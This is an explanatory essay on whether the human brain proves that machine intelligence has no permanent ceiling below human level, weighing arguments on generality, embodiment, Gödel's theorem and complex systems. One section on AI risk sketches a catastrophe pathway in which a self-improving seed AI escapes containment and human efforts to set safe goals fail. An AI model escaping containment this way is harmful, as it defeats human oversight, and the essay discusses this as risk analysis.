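# The human brain as evidence against a permanent ceiling on machine intelligence

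## The argument and what it is used for

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the human brain as evidence that machines can become as intelligent as people. The brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts and obeys the same laws as everything else, and it can prove theorems, run a business and learn a new language. No law of nature forbids these abilities, since at least one arrangement of matter has them. This argument is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calls the brain's energy use "merely a proof of existence" that such effective systems can exist, and adds that other systems might do the same mental work far more or far less efficiently.

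The argument comes up mostly when people discuss whether AI progress could stop, which can mean either a stall or a permanent ceiling. A stall is a period of years in which the general capability of the best AI systems stops rising. A permanent ceiling is a level of general capability that machines never pass, however long people try. A stall doesn't prove that there is a ceiling, since AI could stall for twenty years and then start improving again. Continued progress doesn't rule one out either, because AI could improve for ever and still stay below it. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), gives an example in which each generation of a system improves by half as much as the generation before. If the first gain is half the system's starting intelligence, the gains add up as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, and the system never gets past double its starting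 intelligence.

### The argument step by step

Two more terms are necessary. Human level means able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people do, about as well as competent people do them. A paradigm is a family of methods for building AI that share a core design. The current one is the large language model, which companies train first on text and then by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding outputs that score well. The argument then runs:

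1. Human brains are physical systems, and they have general intelligence.
2. What one physical system does, people can build another physical system to do.
3. So there is no permanent ceiling on machines below human level.
4. So if AI stalls below human level, it has hit a limit of the current paradigm, and the stall will not last for ever.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, a general claim about what people can build. Brains are evidence for premise 1, but premise 2 needs separate support, just as a bird shows that flight is possible but not that anyone will ever build an aeroplane. Step 3 follows from the two premises. Step 4 is less certain, because a stall could have causes other than the paradigm.

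Step 4 is also conditional, and so far AI has not stalled. The broadest running measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch AI, the top score has climbed by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis gave about 15 points a year from April 2024, up from about 8 before. From September 2024 to June 2026, the longest wait for a new record was 104 days. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and two newer models, Fable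 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since overtaken them. Each refit of the index can shift earlier scores, according to Globaia, a site that charts it, so differences of a point or two deserve little trust. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, stood at 164 in Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and at 166 in the October brief. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is hard to verify. A record score also does not amount to human level. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

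### Possible, buildable, and buildable by a date

The word "can" in premise 2 hides three claims of very different strength:

- **Physically possible:** some arrangement of matter other than a brain could do what brains do.
- **Buildable by people:** human beings, with the science and industry they are able to develop, could find such an arrangement and make it.
- **Buildable within a given time:** they will manage it by 2050, say, or within thirty years of a stall.

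The brain is strong evidence that human-level machine intelligence is physically possible. It is weaker evidence that people could build it, since no engineer made the brain, though some writers treat evolution's success as an upper bound on how difficult the task is. It offers very little evidence about when such a machine might be built.

Authors often combine the claims of possibility, affordability and a deadline in one sentence, sometimes on purpose. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises that lead to a catastrophe by 2070. The first is that by then it will "become possible and financially feasible" to build systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, engineering or political strategy. This premise makes all three claims, and the existence of brains is not enough to justify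 them all. Elsewhere Carlsmith drops the deadline and says that "at some point" people will likely be able to create agents that rival or exceed human abilities, unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice or some other disruption of science prevents it.

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the brain argument in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*. An Alignment Forum entry, *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, lists his steps: the human brain is a machine; people will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long; if they emulate it, there will be AI; so, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long. Emulating a brain means running a computer simulation of it detailed enough to behave as it does. The "before long" in the conclusion comes entirely from the premise about when people will be able to emulate the brain, since the fact that the brain is a machine doesn't imply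 that AI will arrive soon.

The physicist Lawrence Krauss, an opponent of the argument, also starts from the brain. In a 2015 essay that Sandberg quotes and answers, Krauss calculated that a computer with the brain's capability would need more than 10 terawatts at current efficiency, and that chips would take about 120 years to catch up with the brain. This is an estimate of when machines could match the brain rather than a permanent limit. Krauss expects thinking computers to need an architecture quite unlike today's, and Sandberg replies that few AI developers, if any, feel bound to current architectures. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean "within centuries", so he and Krauss could both be right.

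### What a stall might have run into

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in 2009 and was annoyed by his phrase "absent defeaters." On his blog Rationally Speaking (2009), Pigliucci reported that when someone asked what would count as a defeater, Chalmers answered that it was more or less anything humans or nature could do to hinder the development of AI. Pigliucci complained that without a classification of these defeaters, the whole argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)."

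That complaint is fair, and it also applies to step 4. Sorting the obstacles resolves it. If AI stalled below human level, it might have hit any of four limits.

- **A limit of the paradigm.** The current methods have given what they can, and a different design on the same chips would go further. Walsh observes that machine-learning algorithms frequently top out on a particular task and that no amount of tweaking then seems to help.
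- **A limit of the substrate**, the physical stuff that does the computing, such as silicon chips or living neurons. Here no design reaches human level on the hardware in question, at least not with any amount of energy or money that people could supply. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers builds his case against artificial general intelligence largely on hardware limits.
- **A limit of human engineering.** A workable design exists, on hardware that people could make, but they never find it or never manage to carry it out. Walsh takes this seriously: people "may or may not have enough intelligence" to design such a system. He also quotes Paul Allen and Mark Greaves on what they call the complexity brake, the tendency of research into natural systems to demand more and more specialised knowledge as it goes deeper.
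- **A limit of physics.** No arrangement of matter whatever could do the job.

The human brain shows that physics permits capability up to the human level. It also shows that at least one substrate is good enough, though that substrate is living tissue, which the chip industry does not use. It shows nothing directly about what human engineers can build. Limits on human engineering could in principle impose a permanent ceiling even if no law of nature does. Chimpanzees, for example, will never build a computer, although physics permits one. People tend to overlook this possibility because they assume that engineers will sooner or later build whatever physics permits.

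So step 4 claims too much. What the existence of brains supports is more modest: if AI stalls below human level, the cause is something other than physics. To get from there to "the current paradigm is at fault", someone has to rule out the substrate and human engineering on separate grounds, and a flat line on a capability index would look the same in every case. (A stall could also come from war, regulation or a decision to stop, in which case AI need not have hit a technical limit at all.)

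### Why the argument matters for AI risk

The roboticist's question of what machines can eventually do matters outside robotics mainly because much of the debate on AI risk depends on it. Roman Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), includes "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the technical ones. Superintelligence means capability far above that of any human, and people who think nobody can ever build it will naturally doubt that it poses a risk.

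Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum show how much this one objection can do in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). They draw a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a disaster down into the conditions it requires. Superintelligence has to be possible. People have to build a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself until it becomes superintelligent. Containment has to fail, human attempts to give the system safe goals have to fail, and the system must not make its own goals safe. If any condition is missing, the catastrophe does not happen. In simplified form:

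$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{built} \mid \text{possible}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{built})$$

Most reasons for optimism only reduce one of these factors. Better containment, for example, lowers the last one, though people can argue about how much. Certainty that machine intelligence has a permanent ceiling sets the first factor to zero, which leaves no need to examine the others. A sceptic who is sure of the ceiling can therefore skip every question about safeguards, and will be right to do so if the ceiling is real and low enough.

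The brain argument removes a permanent ceiling as a reason to assign zero probability to any catastrophe that needs no more than human-level machines. Such machines could still be a long way off, and people disagree about how reassuring that is. Sandberg told Krauss that AI does not have to arrive soon to pose a tough problem, because giving a machine the right values looks so hard. Carlsmith writes that his main arguments do not depend on when the systems arrive, although his probabilities are for 2070. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. Still, a stall that lasted past 2070 would falsify his opening premise as surely as a permanent ceiling would, and it would leave decades to work on safeguards. For anyone deciding what to do this decade, the length of a possible stall may matter more than whether it would eventually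 end.

Many of the catastrophes that worry these authors require machines well above human level, but the brain is an existence proof only for human-level intelligence. Carlsmith thinks human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit" because of the brain's physical handicaps: it has to fit inside a skull, its cells fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and its signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second at best. Walsh is less sure. He expects superhuman AI, and in 2016 he put it only 30 or 40 years away, but he sees little reason why the limits of intelligence must lie far beyond our own. Neither can settle the question by citing the brain's existence. Even Carlsmith's opening premise requires systems that beat the best humans at some tasks, so the brain argument alone doesn't quite establish it.

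## What the human brain demonstrates, and what it does not

Premise 1 of the argument is that human brains are physical systems with general intelligence. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that brains are physical. Whether their intelligence is general is more disputed, and two of the best-known people in AI argued about it publicly in December 2025.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is an illusion. His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because people have too little memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just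 plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and was amazed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could generate. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, no finite system is good at that, and Hassabis conceded that any practical system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns.

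Suppose a hidden rule takes the answers to three yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or a no. The three answers can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the correct output for seven of the eight combinations and has to predict the last one. Exactly two of the 256 rules fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the last case, so any prediction is right under one and wrong under the other. Averaged over all 256 rules, every learner scores 50%, and so does a coin. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the equivalent result for search in 1997. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$ that never try the same point twice,

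$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where $f$ runs over every possible function to be searched, $m$ is the number of points tried and $d_m$ is the list of values found. A method can only do better than average on some problems by doing worse on others.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper LeCun co-authored, uses this theorem to reject any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that covers literally everything computable. François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, had already used it in a 2017 essay, quoted by Mind Matters (2018), to deny that general intelligence exists. But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible rule, including the vast majority that have no pattern at all. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of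 the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the physical universe does not seem to be random in this way. Doing badly in a random universe would not make a learner any less useful in this one.

The theorem also doesn't weaken the brain argument, because it applies to brains and machines alike. If it proved that machines can't reach human-level intelligence, it would also prove that humans can't.

Hassabis's own defence of generality relies instead on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can carry out any calculation that any computer can, with the right program on its tape. Hassabis wrote that brains and today's large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", and that a general system of this sort could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and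 data.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this is far from obvious and that, even if true, it misses the point. Real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple calculation supports this. A patternless rule with 60 yes-or-no inputs needs a table of 2⁶⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁸. Carlsmith puts the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, so each synapse would have to store a thousand bits or more to hold that one table. Machines face much the same limit, since a thousand times the memory allows only ten more inputs.

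Generality in the Turing sense is also too common to support Hassabis's argument. A laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody offers it as evidence that machines can be generally intelligent. It can run any program someone writes for it, within its memory, but finding the right program from experience is much harder, and universality alone doesn't provide that ability. People are impressed by how much the brain learns in a lifetime under its real constraints, and the invention of chess is better evidence of that than Turing universality is.

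If LeCun is right that humans shouldn't be called general, the argument changes very little. Goldfeder and colleagues object that it is circular to define generality in human terms and then hold up humanity as the model of it. That is a fair objection to calling humans general, but it doesn't weaken this argument, because "human level" already means the range of cognitive tasks that people do, however wide that range is. Without the word "general", Premise 1 is that human brains are physical systems with human-range competence. Goldfeder and colleagues also grant that people can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

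LeCun does not believe in a ceiling at the human level either. He and his co-authors propose aiming for superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also do things people cannot. According to Fortune (2026), he and Hassabis both said at Davos in January 2026 that the large language models of the day were not a path to human-level intelligence. The two men disagree about what to call the goal, but neither thinks it is out of reach.

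Under the narrower premise, human brains are evidence only for what human brains do. The existence proof for echolocation, for example, comes from bats. No single brain covers the whole range of human abilities. One person can become a surgeon, a plumber or a number theorist, but hardly anyone becomes all three, and most people could not reach the top of any of these trades. A single brain demonstrates broad, ordinary competence and the capacity to acquire a few specialities, but demonstrating the full range at expert level takes a large population of brains, each with its own training.

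### A brain, or a brain with a body and a culture?

Those experts also relied on their bodies, their upbringing, and what other people already knew to develop their expertise. Some critics think this undermines the comparison with machines.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain. Researchers who believe this see the mind as a kind of computer and think the body matters only for getting information in and actions out. They expect human-level AI once the hardware matches the brain and has the right software. Mitchell comments "No body needed!" after quoting Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power that would probably be enough.

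Mitchell cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain structures behind thought are richly connected to those that handle the senses and movement, and that abstract thinking uses the brain's maps of the body. She also cites evidence from psychology and linguistics that many abstract concepts rest on physical models, which show up in everyday metaphors. Emotions, desires and a sense of self seem to be part of the same integrated system, and she says it is "not at all clear" that anyone can separate them from intelligence.

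If Mitchell is right about all of this, the working example of intelligence is a brain in a body, and a body is as physical as a brain. Engineers can give machines cameras, limbs and years of practice, and Mitchell mentions researchers who work on embodied AI and developmental robotics. She also cites Turing's 1950 suggestion to try building a machine like a child's mind instead of an adult's. She concludes that AI is harder than its enthusiasts think. An argument for a permanent ceiling would need the much stronger claim that some feature of bodies is beyond any machine.

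Language models have also become much better at mathematics and programming since 2021 without having a body, so it is less clear now how much of a body is necessary. This doesn't refute her, since people with bodies wrote the text that the models learned from, and the models may have picked up the results of embodied experience from it. If so, training on text is another way to give a machine what a body provides.

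In his own summary of his 2017 essay, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet objects that a brain is one piece of a broader system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture as a whole, and that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation rather than in the brain. He adds that the environment, not the brain, is the current bottleneck. Carlsmith concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

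Culture may even have helped the human brain grow. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that our ancestors could feed such large brains only because they learned to cook. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may have to forage for up to eight hours a day. Cooking releases far more calories from the same food, and it appeared around the time our ancestors' brains grew past that limit, toward today's 86 billion neurons.

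The popular figure of 20 watts for human general intelligence covers only the brain, which does not produce that intelligence unaided. By the magazine's figure, the brain uses a fifth of the body's resting energy, so the rest of the body needs about 80 watts more. Schools, libraries and laboratories add to that total.

The culture objection still fails as an argument for a ceiling, because schools and libraries are physical and machines can use them. Training a language model largely means feeding it the written record of civilisation, and a machine that can read can also run experiments, consult specialists and work with other machines. For the comparison to be fair, a machine should have an education and colleagues, as a competent person does, before anyone judges that it falls short.

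Chollet also argues that a single human cannot design an intelligence greater than their own in one lifetime. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, he writes that billions of human brains have come and gone without any of them doing so, and that it would have happened by now if it were possible. This is weak evidence, because nearly all of those people lived before there were computers. The argument also fits poorly with the rest of his essay. If intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, then the relevant question is whether civilisation can design a greater intelligence, and its only serious attempt is still under way.

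The forum post *Limits to Learning* presents a version of the culture objection that does lead to a ceiling, claiming that data sets a fundamental limit to intelligence on any substrate. A machine that could only absorb what people had already written down might well stop near the level of the writers. But people once had no written record at all, and they learned by observing the world and trying things. Whatever limit data imposes, it did not prevent human civilisation. It could keep a machine that learns only from a fixed stock of text below human level, but not every kind of machine.

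### Levels above the human

The human brain shows that any ceiling that physics puts on capability is at least as high as the human level, but not how much higher it might be. Einstein's existence is equally compatible with a ceiling just above his ability and one a million times higher.

Walsh points out that human intelligence varies from person to person and asks whether machines are supposed to pass the average or the smartest human ever. An existence proof needs only one case, so the ceiling on each task is at least as high as the best performance by any person, which is far above what most people can do. A machine that matched the best mathematician at mathematics, the best surgeon at surgery and so on would outclass every individual who has ever lived, although no brain demonstrates that one system can have all of those skills at once.

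Organisations combine the abilities of many people. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who says that greater-than-human intelligences are already "all around us" and advance science and technology in ways that unaided individuals can't. No one person could design and build a 747, but a company can, and a company is a physical system too. That raises the minimum height of any ceiling on machine intelligence from the level of the best individual to that of the best human group.

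Copying puts this level within reach of machines. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems are much easier to edit and duplicate than brains, and that information is easier to transfer between them. Training a thousand engineers takes decades and a thousand people, whereas a thousand copies of one machine engineer need only the hardware to run on. So if human-level machines exist, organisations of them should be able to do roughly what organisations of people do. This is the most conservative route past individual human ability, since beyond the existence proof it assumes only that software can be copied and that the copies can cooperate. Carlsmith thinks such organisations could go further than human ones, which he says "remain constrained by human abilities".

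Speed is the next step up, but hardware speeds alone don't show how fast a machine mind would run. Carlsmith takes his comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times the top firing rate of a neuron, and light in an optical cable is about a million times faster than a nerve signal. But a chip may need a great many cycles to do what a neuron does in one firing, so the speed of a machine mind depends on how much computation it needs.

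Walsh raises a different objection, adapted from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. This is true of dogs, but the objection is weaker for a machine already at human level, because a competent engineer who thought a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Such an engineer might never have an idea beyond other engineers, but would still be a formidable competitor.

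For some problems, though, even an enormous increase in speed helps very little. Walsh observes that exponential improvements cannot overcome computational complexity. If solving a problem requires checking every combination of *n* items, each extra item doubles the work, so a machine ten million times faster can handle only about 23 more items in the same time (2²³ is a little over eight million). Walsh admits that clever shortcuts often avoid this in practice, but he thinks there are limits to how good they can get. Some problems have no general solution. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, believes that no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. These limits are real, but nothing suggests that they are close to the level of human intelligence.

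Machines might surpass people not only in number and speed but also in kind, by understanding things that no person or committee could. The human brain's existence doesn't show that such minds are possible, so the case depends on what limits the brain. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about these limits, and *The Physical Limits to Genius* collects much of it. A bigger brain needs longer wiring, which delays signals. Thicker nerve fibres would speed them up, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed. Thinner fibres would save space, but below a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres they become too noisy, because a single molecular gate that opens by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's smallest fibres already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. The neuroscientist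 Simon Laughlin concludes that the cells of the cortex work "pretty close to the physical limit".

All of these are limits on neurons. If communication within the brain limits human intelligence, a system with faster and more reliable wiring should do better. There is some evidence that communication matters. In one study that the magazine describes, people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. In another, of 29 healthy people, those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory. These are correlations within a narrow range, and the second sample is tiny, so they are a weak basis for predictions about machines with a million times the signal speed.

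Carlsmith also appeals to variation among people and between species. People differ a good deal in cognitive ability although their brains share a basic design, so the typical brain is clearly not the best that the design allows. But the best brains may be close to the limit. Sprinters also vary, and the fastest is probably not far from the limit for human legs. The comparison between species is better evidence, because it suggests that the step from ape to human brought a huge gain in capability for two to four times the neurons. If Herculano-Houzel is right that food was the constraint, which data centres don't face, more neurons might still have been useful when brains stopped growing.

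There is also some evidence for a ceiling. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals all use the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, even though their brains look nothing alike. When evolution keeps arriving at the same solution, there may be little room to improve on it. Nobody knows whether any such limit comes from neurons, in which case chips might escape it, or from the tasks themselves, in which case they would not. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead.

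Walsh would take that possibility seriously for machines as well. He accepts that the physical limits on electronic machines are likely to be much higher than those on brains. But complex systems also have limits that are not stated in any law of physics, and his example is Dunbar's number, the ceiling of roughly 100 to 250 stable relationships in a human social group. He has this kind of limit in mind when he doubts that there must be much room above human intelligence.

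Chollet goes further and gives a reason the limit might be close. In a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an "optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder: once the ball is nearly round, there is not much left to gain. On this view, better systems approach the bound but never pass it. The view is coherent, but it places the limit close to us only if people are already near the bound, and the existence of brains does not show that they are.

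Chess is evidence against that premise, at least for one task. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Chess programs showed that even the best grandmasters are far from perfect play, which people might not have guessed beforehand. Chollet could reply that these programs win by memory and search, whereas his ratio measures how efficiently a system turns what it is given into skill. That reply would save the bound but make it matter less, because a machine with an ordinary ratio could still far outperform people if it were given vastly more to work with.

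There is decent evidence that capability can exceed the human level on particular tasks, and on many others through extra copies and speed. For capability far above the human level on everything, the evidence is mostly a list of human handicaps that machines don't share. That makes Carlsmith's view more plausible than a ceiling just above the human level, though Walsh is right that nobody has shown where the limit is.

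AI may also stall at different levels in different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating intelligence as one linear quantity and predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. If so, AI could stall far above people in mathematics and below them at running a small shop. The brain argument would still apply to running a shop, since physics evidently allows people to do it, but it would not apply to mathematics beyond human ability, where a physical limit could be the cause.

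## Whether what a brain does, a machine can do

Premise 2 is that people can build a physical system to do whatever another physical system does. Its defenders usually have computers in mind, and so rely on the strong premise that a digital computer with the right program could do whatever a brain does. The argument needs only the weak premise that some artefact, digital or not, could do so.

### What the argument needs

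The strong premise rests on the physical Church-Turing thesis. According to the original thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached independently in the 1930s, a Turing machine can compute anything a person can work out by following fixed rules with pen and paper. According to the physical version, a Turing machine can also compute the outputs of any physical system that turns inputs into outputs by running its natural course.

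Fox supports the physical version in three steps. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics underlies everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may need exponentially more time. If all this is right, a laptop with unlimited memory and time could compute anything a brain can.

No real laptop has either. An exact description of 300 interacting two-state particles can take 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Few neuroscientists think that thought depends on quantum effects of this kind, so a far coarser simulation would probably be enough, but that is an extra assumption. Fox quotes Turing's remark that the original thesis lies "between a theorem and a definition". The physical version is a generalisation about nature that new physics could overturn.

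The brain argument does not depend on any of this, because a supposed ceiling is refuted if even one kind of machine passes it. Even if every digital computer fell short, a device that worked with light, or with neurons in a dish, might still reach human level.

The weak premise is close to certain as a claim about physics. If physics determines how brains behave, a second lump of matter arranged like a brain would behave like one. It is less clear whether people could make one, and some critics say that nobody can manufacture brain-like hardware at all. The premise also becomes safer as the definition of "machine" widens. Hardly anyone will deny it if a brain grown from stem cells in a laboratory counts as a machine, but that definition will disappoint people who wanted to know about computers.

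If only the weak premise holds, machines might lose the advantage of easy copying, since each device whose skill depended on the state of some tissue might have to learn everything from scratch, as people do. Estimates of how much computing power matches a brain would lose most of their usefulness. Digital AI could also stall permanently, hurting companies that had invested in chips, even though no ceiling applied to machines in general.

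Both premises assume physicalism, at least about behaviour, meaning that physical causes determine what a brain does. A dualist who thinks that a non-physical mind steers the brain can reject both. Fox raises the old objection that a non-physical event could make a difference only by causing a physical event that would not otherwise have happened. Fox quotes Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who ask why scientists who found such an event wouldn't simply count it as new physics. Dualism about consciousness alone doesn't undermine the argument, which concerns only what brains can do. Chalmers is a dualist of that sort, and he defends the emulation argument.

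### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas attacked the strong premise in a 1961 paper, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the attack in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both start from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. It applies to any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that F never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly if F contains no proof of G. If F contained a proof of G, that proof could be checked within F, so F would also prove the denial of G and be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore contains no proof of G, which means that G is true.

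Lucas's argument then goes:

1. Suppose that some machine matches a human mathematician. The arithmetic that it can prove makes up a formal system F.
2. F is consistent, so the machine cannot prove G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine doesn't match the mathematician after all.

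Hilary Putnam had already identified the problem with step 3 in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. People are confident that the axioms in a textbook are consistent, but F would have to capture everything a mathematician could ever accept, and nobody has written down such a system, let alone checked it. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege founded arithmetic on axioms that looked obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

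Penrose replied that mathematicians make slips, but that their settled judgements are sound and they know it. This is a claim about an idealised mathematician. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who asks what sort of human the machine is supposed to match, and in which outputs. A real mathematician produces only a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a machine can reproduce any finite list. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley made fun of Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can assert it consistently, but nobody infers that Lucas is less intelligent.

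Penrose reasoned that if no computer can match human understanding, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, where gravity influences the collapse of quantum states in a way that no algorithm can reproduce. Few physicists or neuroscientists accept their proposal. However, Fox's three steps do not refute it, because they assume the quantum mechanics that Penrose believes is incomplete.

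If Penrose is right, the strong premise is false, and no digital computer will ever think as people do. But microtubules are made of protein, which cells assemble from nutrients in food. If brains can use a non-computable process, a machine could use it too if it contained microtubules or something else whose quantum states collapsed in the same way. To establish a permanent ceiling on machine intelligence, Penrose would also have to claim that the process can occur only in living brains, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that claim.

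### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith need no unknown physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call their view a version of strict materialism. They still hold that human-level AI is impossible, because nobody can ever obtain the mathematical model that it would require. The essay defends their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, sets out the book's argument in eight steps, of which these do the work:

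1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that predicts its behaviour.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the brain, which takes such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer it.

"Complex" is a technical term here. A complex system evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed space of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith put all organisms into this class and the whole of inanimate nature as well. What makes such systems impossible to model, in their view, is that they are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once:

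$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

Here $X(t)$ is some quantity at time $t$ and $E[X]$ is its average over all cases. They borrow an example of failure from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing typically has their wealth multiplied by about √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%, and almost certainly ends up with next to nothing.

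Machine learning comes with a performance guarantee only when the data a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and keep generating situations unlike earlier ones. On their view, the two distributions will therefore always differ, so excellent results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

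But a missing guarantee does not imply impossibility. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, and there is a simple way to win it. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round and keeps the rest safe has a typical growth factor of √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006, and a one-line program could follow that rule. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity makes real systems hard.

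People have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are materialists, so in their view a physical organ weighing about a kilogram and a half has this ability. The brain surely doesn't contain an exact model of the world, so it must be possible to cope with a complex world without one.

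Rapaport's main complaint is that the book confuses two senses of "cannot". It might mean that mathematicians know of no method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method is possible. The book's evidence supports only the first claim, but its conclusion needs the second. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in Landgrebe and Smith. They dismiss the prospect of a revolution in mathematics by appealing to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Even the complex-systems textbook they cite, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them algorithmic.

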